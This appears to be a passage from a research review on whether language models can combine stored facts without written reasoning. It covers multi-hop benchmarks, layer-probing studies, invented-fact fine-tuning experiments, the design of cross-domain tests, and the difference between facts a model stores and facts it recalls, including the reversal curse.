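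*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports the layer account with a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on invented symbols, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The network learned all the individual facts, but its two-hop training questions used only some of them. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second hop in a training question. If that fact had appeared in training only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the network could state the fact when asked directly.

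This happens because the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question and the upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Training the upper layers on the missing facts substantially improved the results. Making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four also helped substantially, because it gives the second hop the same stored facts as the first. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a related weakness in full-size models such as GPT-4o, which failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

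### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model works through a chain in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, checked this on MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops. They used Patchscopes on two models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and looked at questions for which the model had answered the whole chain and every single fact correctly. These are the average layers at which the names first became readable:

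| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. Early layers can produce noisy text under Patchscopes, but the result held when they filtered the output. They also report that inversion became more common in individual questions as the number of hops grew. The averages for GPT-J are less convincing because even with four hops, its answer became readable about four layers after the first bridge entity, and only 42 questions were available.

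In the alternative account, early layers recall many facts loosely connected with the question, including facts from later hops, and deeper attention layers then pick out the answer. Resolving the hops in order is the most likely path under this account, but not the only one. The model has read the whole question by the last token, so the question's wording may suggest an answer before the model has worked out the intermediate names.

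To see whether such early signals affect the answer, the researchers ran each question normally and again with noise added to the first subject. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one. The effect of an activation at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the resulting fall in the probability of the right answer $o$:

$$\text{IE}(i, l) = P_{\text{clean}}[o] - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,l)}[o].$$

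In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and the difference grew on longer chains. In Llama 3, early activations at the last few tokens mattered much less than those at the subject. GPT-J, the weaker model, may therefore have relied more on early guesses.

Liu and colleagues found no inversion at two hops, so this doesn't overturn the two-hop results of Biran and colleagues. It does weaken the expectation in *Hopping Too Late* that longer chains work in a similar way. Under both accounts, a model can know a fact and still fail to use it in a chain. When GPT-J and Llama 3 failed questions despite knowing each individual fact, the names from later hops were harder to read in the early layers, and the final answer often didn't stand out in the deeper ones.

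### Accuracy by number of hops

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures for open models in *ImplicitHop*, published in October. They built chains of one to six hops, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", from 30 Wikidata relations. They dropped a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in it, or if an earlier entity's name contained a later one's. They tested each model with reasoning switched off, using only chains for which it could state every fact.

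With no supporting facts in the prompt, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, and none exceeded 12% on questions with four or more hops. They answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt listed the facts, even though it used invented names and included 16 decoy chains. On six-hop questions, accuracy was 2–6% from memory alone, 4–29% when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, and 36–71% when it gave them under real names. With real names, the models could combine the prompt with what they had stored, but they may also have chosen a plausible answer without following every step.

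Having the facts in the prompt does not always help this much. Detkov and colleagues also gave the same three models a list of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. The models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Roughly one point in seven lies two steps away in such a network, so the lowest scores are no better than a random pick. This task may be harder than following a chain of facts because each point usually has several neighbours, rather than one next step, and the model has to exclude points that are too close.

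The *ImplicitHop* results also suggest a problem with the evidence for layer-order inversion. By Liu and colleagues' counts, Llama 3 8B answered 275 of the 672 four-hop MQuAKE questions whose individual facts it knew, or 41%. This older and fairly small model probably doesn't combine facts so much better than the three newer ones. MQuAKE's answers may be easier to guess, and a guess could well become readable before the bridge entity.

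In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested closed models on chains of facts linked by numbers ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). Each chain starts with a whole number, such as the age at which someone died or the atomic number of an element. That number then selects an element, a US state by order of joining the union, or an award winner by year. The chain can continue to the state's motto or the winner's date of birth. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium.

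Greenblatt chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and avoided using the same kind of step twice in a question. The model had to begin its response with the answer. Apart from this restriction, the questions are not too hard, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

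In some runs, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The GPT-4 row shows the model's best score across prompt formats.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro did much better than GPT-4, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Every model was at or near chance on four hops.

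The gain from filler is hard to explain if the only limit is a shortage of layers. The filler numbers contain no relevant facts, and because they are fixed in advance, they cannot carry a late result back to the first layer as a written bridge entity does. They give the network more token positions at which to process the question in parallel. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

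A related test shows how much accuracy falls when a question adds a dependent step. When asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they scored 36.0% and 7.3%. Both versions drew on nearly the same pool of facts, so the models' main difficulty was using the sum to look up another fact, rather than recalling two facts side by side.

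The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated the scores, and Greenblatt puts the chance of a significant overestimate at slightly under 10%. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

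Neither Greenblatt nor Detkov and colleagues give results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Outside testers could run such tests more easily on Opus 5 than on Astra, because users can turn off reasoning only in Opus 5.

### Arranging the training text

The order and grouping of training documents can also affect how well a model combines facts. Training software usually joins several documents into one long sequence to save computing time, a practice called document packing. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of documents per sequence affects a model's ability to combine facts. They further trained three small open models on Wikipedia articles from two multi-hop question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and then trained them to answer such questions without the articles.

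The researchers call this latent reasoning because the model has to rely on stored knowledge. But the model writes out the articles it recalls before it answers, so bridge entities can appear in the text. The results may therefore not apply when a model answers immediately.

Packing a few articles together helped. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on HotpotQA. The last column shows how often the model named a correct article but misstated its contents.

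| Articles per sequence | Right answers | Misstated articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 13.4% |
| 8 | 62.1% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 47.4% |

Llama 3.2 3B gained more, rising from 62.3% to 79.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with six articles per sequence. Packing also improved the choice of articles and, in small packs, their accuracy, so some of the extra right answers probably came from better recall rather than from combining information better.

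The benefit depended on letting the model connect the articles during training. When the researchers blocked attention between articles, packing two together raised accuracy by only 2.5 points in one run and 0.2 in another. The pairs or their order also had to vary. Keeping both fixed throughout training gave an accuracy of 57.0%, slightly below the result without packing. Occasionally reversing the order within the fixed pairs raised it to 61.2%, and forming new pairs in each round of training raised it to 63.7%.

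The researchers drew each of these groups from the list of articles attached to a single benchmark question, which includes both the articles needed for the answer and misleading ones. Two facts from the same chain could therefore appear side by side in training. General training text has no such lists, so a developer would need another way to find related documents. Packing also required more training. Gemma 2 2B's training loss levelled off after about 1.6 million articles when they were processed one at a time, compared with 2.8 million in groups of four and 5.5 million in groups of eight.

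## Chains whose facts come from different domains

Packing related articles together probably helped because the model met both facts at once. Facts from different subjects seldom share a document, so chains that cross domains might be expected to fail more often. Whether they do depends on what "different domains" means. A chain can cross domains in three senses:

- Its facts carry different subject labels, such as biography and sport.
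- Its bridge entity is of a type that links many subjects, such as a year or a country.
- Its facts rarely occurred together in the training text.

A chain can cross domains even when its facts appear in the same document. The "Superstition" question goes from popular music to family biography, but any long article about Stevie Wonder is likely to mention both his hit song and his mother. Conversely, a question about the birthplace of an obscure politician's wife involves only biography, but perhaps no document gives both the marriage and the birthplace.

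### How a shortcut can answer the question

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, whose work on shortcuts came up in the previous section, give an example that goes from biography to sport by way of a year. The prompt asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It rests on two triples:

- (Scarlett Johansson, year of birth, 1984)
- (1984, Summer Olympics host country, United States)

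A model could get this right without recalling 1984. Johansson is American, and a lot of text mentions her and the United States together, so her name alone makes the right answer more likely. The end of the prompt does too, because the United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country. Each of these is a shortcut, a way to reach the right final answer without using the intermediate fact.

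Changing the person to Adele makes the question a better test. She was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Summer Olympics, so the right answer is South Korea, which has no obvious connection to her. If a model answers "United Kingdom", it probably relied on that country's association with her name. If it answers "United States", it may have guessed the most frequent host. A tester can also leave the person out and see which country the model names.

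### SOCRATES

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset on this principle, called SOCRATES (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"). They chose relations for which the first subject and the final answer are unlikely to appear together, then removed questions where the two might still have done so in the training data. They also removed questions that a model could guess, or could answer because one name partly matched another.

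Their measure, latent composability, is how often a model that knows both facts also answers the chained question correctly without writing out its reasoning. It equals one minus the compositionality gap for immediate answers. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country and only about 5% when it was a year. Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning.

The contrast between countries and years is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of bridge type, because a year and a country can't take the same relations and so the second facts also differ. No one can fully rule out shortcuts in closed models either, because their training text is secret. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* notes that filtering documents on that scale is notoriously difficult even with access to the text.

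The same paper found similar unevenness with a different set of real facts. It tested 19 models on two-hop questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues, and counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. When answering without writing out their reasoning, many models answered no questions correctly in most categories.

The 5% figure for years is also out of date as a guide to current models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop chains whose facts were linked by numbers, some of which served as years. Those questions use different facts, so comparing the two figures does not measure progress on the same task.

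### Teaching a model invented facts

Invented facts avoid the problem of not knowing what text a model was trained on, because the model can't have seen them before. For its main experiment, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* made up 693 chains about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

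For 450 of the chains, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so the models had plenty of practice at the task. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. The models were then tested on the two-hop questions for these 243 chains, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

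All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen gave the right city about the same probability as cities taken at random from other questions.

Storing facts in the wrong layers doesn't fully explain the failure. If it did, facts spread evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 didn't help either. The model learned to do this only for the people in the two-hop training questions.

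One of the two changes that helped was putting both facts in the same training document, which raised Llama's accuracy above chance. Adding a little related text between the facts, such as the couple's heights and their love of climbing, made hardly any difference. Adding facts about ten other couples brought accuracy back down to chance, although the model still gave the right answers slightly more probability than random ones. The researchers suggest that when both facts share a document, the first person's name directly predicts the city. If so, part of the improvement comes from a shortcut the model learned in training.

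The other change was to make only the first fact fictional. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked about Scala's creator or release year, which the model had to know from its original training. They did this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, covering such things as favourite languages and countries of birth. The average results were:

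| Question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Invented first fact | Over 99% |
| Real second fact | About 65% |
| Both together, no written reasoning | About 20% |

Llama knew only about 65% of the second facts, and it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs for which it knew both facts. No document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so this is good evidence that the model can combine two facts it learned separately. Accuracy varied a lot with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer.

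The researchers found this success surprising and did not claim to explain it. They hypothesize that the failures occur because the model learns the bridge entity in two separate roles. In training, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and also to look up facts when it reads "Hay". In a two-hop question, it has to look up a fact from its own internal version of the answer, which may have the wrong form for that. A real programming language has appeared in both roles many times, which may be why it works better as a bridge, though the experiment did not test this.

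The two set-ups also differ in wording. Only the questions with real second facts gave the first step its own sentence ("Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen"), which may have made it easier to resolve. Early trials ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases as the main cause. Fine-tuning may store facts differently from the original training, so a failure with invented facts does not prove that models would fail with real ones.

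### Exposure to combined facts

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* avoids that last objection by training small models from scratch on text about invented people, who are split into two groups. The text gives individual facts about everyone, but it includes combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one group. Friends always belong to the same group, so nobody in the held-out group serves as a bridge entity during training.

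The researchers tried nine mixtures of training text, which presented the facts as sentences or as triples, with or without the bridge entity's name. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions about 75% of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out group. These are some of the results for the smallest model, which has 124 million parameters:

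| Combined facts in the training text | Exposed people, two hops | Held-out people, two hops |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that do not name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that do not name the friend | 71% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence and both kinds of triple | 76% | 1% |

With the last mixture, the model could still answer 82% of single-fact questions about held-out people, so missing facts explain little of the failure. A model built like Llama 3 showed the same pattern. Naming the friend in the training text did not help by itself, possibly because the test does not give the model the name.

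The model may have memorised many of the correct answers counted in the 76%, because its training text had already given combined facts about the exposed people. Three-hop accuracy was about 1% even for these people, which suggests that the model had not learned a general method of combining facts. The paper concludes that the extra text creates associations for particular people rather than a reusable skill.

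### Which kind of crossing predicts failure

We can compare the experiments using the three senses of crossing a domain, but their percentages are only roughly comparable because SOCRATES counts only questions for which the model knows both facts.

| Chain | Different subject labels? | Bridge entity | Facts apart in training? | Right answers, no written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented spouse's birthplace | No | Person | Yes | Chance |
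| The same, both facts in one document | No | Person | No | Above chance |
| Invented friend's details, held-out people | No | Person | Yes | 1–2% |
| Invented person's favourite language, and its creator | Yes | Programming language | Yes | About 20%, averaged with similar chains |
| SOCRATES, linked by a country | Varies | Country | Probably | Up to 80% |
| SOCRATES, linked by a year | Varies | Year | Probably | About 5% |

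Subject labels are the worst predictor of failure. The question about a spouse's birthplace involves only biography, yet models fail it completely. The question about a favourite language combines a person's tastes with the history of computing, and Llama could sometimes answer such questions. Different labels might still make a chain somewhat harder, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for failure.

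The bridge entity's type makes a large difference. Countries and years both link subjects, yet countries gave the best results and years nearly the worst, so whether a type links subjects doesn't explain the difference.

Training exposure fits the results best if it means practice using the second fact as the second step of a chain, rather than seeing the two facts together. Models can chain facts that were kept apart in training. Llama never saw Nadia's facts alongside Scala's, and the SOCRATES questions exclude pairs that might have co-occurred. In the failures with invented facts, the model had never had to use the second fact as a second step. Similarly, the small eight-layer network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* could answer new questions if their second fact had already served as a second step.

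This could also explain the difference between countries and years. Ordinary text often contains phrases like "the capital of her native country", where a reader has to work out the country and then recall something about it. Readers probably have to do this less often with years, because writers usually just give the year. Nobody seems to have counted such phrases, so this is a conjecture.

### A small pilot with mixed subjects

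Yu and colleagues ran a pilot test that they describe as cross-domain. It adds scientific facts to their historical ones, with 411 facts and 188 chained questions about what happened between two events, how events fit a timeline, and how things are classified. The double gate described earlier removed about half of the questions for each model. The table compares failures on the rest with those on the paper's set of 360 short questions:

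| Model | Short questions | Mixed-subject questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 360 (0%) | 21 of 100 (21.0%) |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 59 of 360 (16.4%) | 21 of 88 (23.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 360 (10.8%) | 26 of 98 (26.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 60 of 360 (16.7%) | 25 of 77 (32.5%) |

All four models failed more often on the mixed questions, but this doesn't show that crossing domains was the reason, because the pilot has no single-subject questions of equal difficulty for comparison. Qwen3 failed more than half of the four-fact questions in the main benchmark, so harder questions about one subject can easily produce a 21% failure rate. It's also unclear how many individual chains combine a scientific fact with a historical one.

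In the main benchmark, which the paper treats as covering a single domain, models have to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing and the end of the First World War in order. Labelled by subject, these events belong to medicine, spaceflight and military history. Whether a test counts as cross-domain can therefore depend on how finely its makers divide subjects.

The failure counts are uncertain too. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the pilot's facts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some are wrong. The 21 failures counted for Qwen3 include the correct answer about Yuri Gagarin mentioned earlier. The researchers reviewed all 251 failures from the two sets in the table and attributed 28% to formatting or scoring. Like the main test, the pilot allowed some written reasoning, so it provides little evidence about latent reasoning.

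The paper says the pilot preserves the models' ranking, but its figures show DeepHermes ahead of Qwen2.5 on the mixed questions and behind it on the short ones. With so few questions, even the gap between Qwen3 and Mistral could be due to chance.

### Knowledge differs by domain

A model may fail a chain that crosses domains because it knows less about one of them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compares models' knowledge of six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Each question asks for a single fact, so "cross-domain" in the paper's subtitle refers to comparing domains, not to chains between them.

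The models had no tools, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a},$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ incorrect, $p$ partially correct and $a$ not attempted. A model that declines every question scores 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models.

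No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score, 4.8, and came first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have since replaced these, but there is little reason to think they know every subject equally well.

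The index measures a mix of knowledge and caution, so a tester can't use it to correct the results of a test of chains. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, but Claude scored higher because it gave fewer wrong answers. To compare chains, the tester needs each model's accuracy on the facts in those chains.

Uneven knowledge can make a model look worse at combining facts across domains than it is. Suppose a model recalls 90% of biography facts and 60% of chemistry facts, independently, and combines recalled facts without error. It would answer 81% of two-hop questions within biography, 54% of those that combine biography with chemistry, and 36% of those within chemistry. Its accuracy is 27 points lower on the mixed questions than on the biography questions only because it recalls fewer chemistry facts.

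The mixed chains therefore have to be compared with both single-domain groups. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the recall rates in the two domains and $c$ is the chance of combining two recalled facts, the expected accuracies are

$$P_{AA} = c\,r_A^2, \qquad P_{BB} = c\,r_B^2, \qquad P_{AB} = c\,r_A r_B = \sqrt{P_{AA}\,P_{BB}}.$$

In the example, $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.36} = 0.54$, which equals the accuracy of the mixed chains. Only a result clearly below this value would suggest that crossing domains itself causes errors. The formula assumes independent recall and the same $c$ in both domains, so it works as a first check but can't replace testing each fact.

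### What a fair test would need

No closed-book test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare chains within a domain with matched chains across domains, although a small one could easily have been missed. *MultiHoax* (2025), which tests whether models notice false premises in multi-hop questions, comes fairly close. It reports accuracy by category of knowledge, with science and technology highest and art and literature among the lowest, but it does not separate chains that stay within one domain from chains that cross domains.

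A fair test could use pairs of questions that share their bridge entity and their second fact. For example:

- Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Adele was born?
- Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Wimbledon FC won the FA Cup?

Both go through 1988 to South Korea. The first starts in biography and the second in sport, so only the second stays within one subject. A difference in accuracy over many such pairs could not come from the bridge entity's type or from ignorance of the second fact. Several other controls would still be necessary:

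1. Check that the model recalls each fact reliably in several wordings, since it may recall facts less reliably in subjects it knows less well.
2. Remove pairs in which either first subject often appears with the final answer, and match the rest on how often they do. Football articles may mention the Olympics more than articles about singers do.
3. Ask each question with the first subject missing, and drop it if the model still gives the right answer.
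4. Fix the subject labels before testing, and have people assign them who do not know the results.
5. Include pairs that end in biography as well as pairs that end in sport, so that the direction of the crossing does not decide the result.
6. Run every question both with and without written reasoning. If a difference disappears with written reasoning, the problem lies in latent reasoning and not in the facts.

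The test would also have to be much larger than the pilot. A tester needs about 385 questions in each of two independent groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% between them. Matching the pairs closely could lower that number, but testers would have to start with many more questions because they would remove those with missing facts or possible shortcuts.

Most of these controls need only the model's answers, but checking for co-occurrence requires the training text. If the developer keeps that text secret, a tester can search public text collections as a rough guide. If the developer allows fine-tuning, a tester can instead teach the model invented first facts from both domains, such as a fictional singer's year of birth and the year a fictional club won a cup. Neither the singer nor the club could have appeared with South Korea in the original training text.

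## Facts a model stores but does not recall

When a model gets a sub-question wrong, testers usually drop the whole chain, because a model can't combine facts it lacks. But the model may have stored the fact, like the model in the earlier example that can answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band first played at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes facts a model lacks from facts it stores but does not recall.

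### Encoded and known

For each fact, the entity that comes first in the Wikipedia article is the subject, and the later one is the object. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades eight replies to each question. With $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect replies, the grade of question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

The formula excludes replies that are partly correct or that the grader cannot judge, so three correct replies, one incorrect reply and four excluded replies give a grade of 0.75.

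A fact $f$ is encoded if the model passes at least one of a set of prompts $\mathcal{E}_f$ that resemble its training text. It is known if the model passes every question in a set $Q_f$:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

One of the facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. In shortened form, the prompts are:

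| Tests | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The article's opening, up to "along with bassist ___" | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding | The same opening, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowledge, two phrasings | Who was the bassist that formed Love and Money with the three from Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowledge, two phrasings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |

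The second encoding prompt is there because a chat model may continue an article sensibly without stating the fact.

The two definitions differ because they support different claims. If the model succeeds once in the article's own context, that is good evidence that it has stored the fact, even if it fails the other encoding prompt. Knowledge here means being able to produce the fact whatever the phrasing or direction, so any failure counts against it.

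This difference creates a gap between the two measures even when recall is no harder than completion. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) but know only 66% ($0.9^4$), so a third of the facts would appear stored but unrecalled. Taking the majority of eight replies removes much of the random variation within a question, but the size of the gap still depends on how many questions the model has to pass.

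### Five knowledge profiles

Calderon and colleagues ask the knowledge questions with and without reasoning, which gives each fact one of five profiles. They always test encoding without reasoning, since a model could otherwise work out an answer it had not stored. This is how the profiles would apply to the Oasis fact:

| Profile | Encoded | Known directly | Known with reasoning | What the model does |
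|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required | Names the club or the band at once, whichever the question asks for |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | Answers reliably only after going over, say, the band's early years in Manchester |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | Completes the article with "Boardwalk" but fails at least one of the four questions |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | Can neither complete the article nor answer reliably |
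| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | Works out the answer from other facts, such as the Boardwalk's role in the Manchester music scene |

A model could in principle know a fact directly without encoding it, but this happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases. The researchers attribute those cases to sampling noise or grading errors and leave them out.

### Results on WikiProfile

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: two for encoding, four for knowledge, and multiple-choice versions of those four. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to remove any with several answers. The researchers tested 13 models with and without reasoning and collected about 4.5 million replies. The table shows the share of facts with each of the four main profiles, in percent:

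| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

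Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even with reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall failures outnumbered missing facts by almost seven to one.

Much of the shortfall comes from requiring the model to answer questions in both directions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but passed all four for only about 65%. A user who asks only direct questions would therefore see far fewer recall failures than the table suggests.

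The larger Gemma models were better at both storing facts and recalling them. The largest encoded over five times as many facts as the smallest, and it failed to recall 41% of the facts it encoded, compared with 91% for the smallest. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that increasing a model's size helps it store facts but does not necessarily help it recall them. Recall failures did rise as a share of all facts, from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but only because the largest encoded so many more facts.

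### Does the article give the answer away?

A model that completes an article correctly may have inferred the answer from the passage instead of remembering it. The candidate passages had a median length of 100 words, which is long enough to contain hints. One example in the instructions for writing questions describes a dangerous tackle in American football and names Roy Williams as the player most closely associated with it. The missing words at the end are the press's name for the rule against the tackle, "The Roy Williams Rule", which a model could guess even if it had never read about the rule.

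To avoid giving away the answer, the researchers kept the full answer out of the passage and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that it judged easy to guess. They told it, for example, to reject "Iran" as a country bordering the Strait of Hormuz if the passage gave the strait's name in Persian. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so most passages do not give the answer away to a weak model. But this is limited reassurance about GPT-5, which has far more background knowledge for interpreting hints.

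Stronger evidence comes from the questions that GPT-5 answered without the passage. It recalled 61.6% of the facts directly. With reasoning, it could answer all four questions about another 21.5%, so the passage is not the only evidence that it stores those facts. The objection mainly affects the 12.2% classed as recall failures, some of which GPT-5 may not have stored. Even if it stored none of them, it would still have needed reasoning to produce about a fifth of the facts in the benchmark.

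A model can't have stored facts about events after its training data ends. A tester could therefore give it similar passages about such events, and the share it completes correctly would show how often the model can infer the answer from the passage alone.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failures are more common for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the 20% of Wikipedia articles with the fewest page views and the 20% with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the obscure articles and 99.5% of those from the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier research generally attributed errors about rare facts to limited storage capacity. These results suggest that strong models store many rare facts but cannot recall them reliably, at least when Wikipedia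 covers them. Page views measure readers' interest, so they only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text.

All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts from reverse questions than from direct ones. The encoding prompts ask for the same entity as the direct questions, which could bias the comparison, but the gap remained when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

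A more extreme version of this gap is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on facts about fictional celebrities, each stated in only one order, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a model was asked to complete a sentence that began with the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

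More training text alone does not solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely, so many facts may occur in only one order. Training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of a one-billion-parameter model, which then had a 50% success rate on reversed facts, compared with almost zero after training on forward facts alone.

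### Recognising an answer and producing it

Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. They reason that a model with no link from Bobby Paterson back to Love and Money should struggle with the reverse question in any format. But when given four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but often fail to produce the answer.

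However, recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The options in the Paterson question are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can start from each name and check whether it leads to Bobby Paterson, which requires only the forward fact. It can also rule out Friends Again, because the question mentions that band. A model that guessed blindly would rarely pass, since the chance of getting more than half of eight replies right is about 3%. But a model that consistently picked the most plausible option could pass without knowing the fact.

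The experiments with invented celebrities support this explanation. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports that models trained on a fact in one order could sometimes use it in the other order when a multiple-choice question showed both the name and the description. Success depended on how the training sentences were structured. The models could recognise an answer even though no training sentence had stated the fact in reverse.

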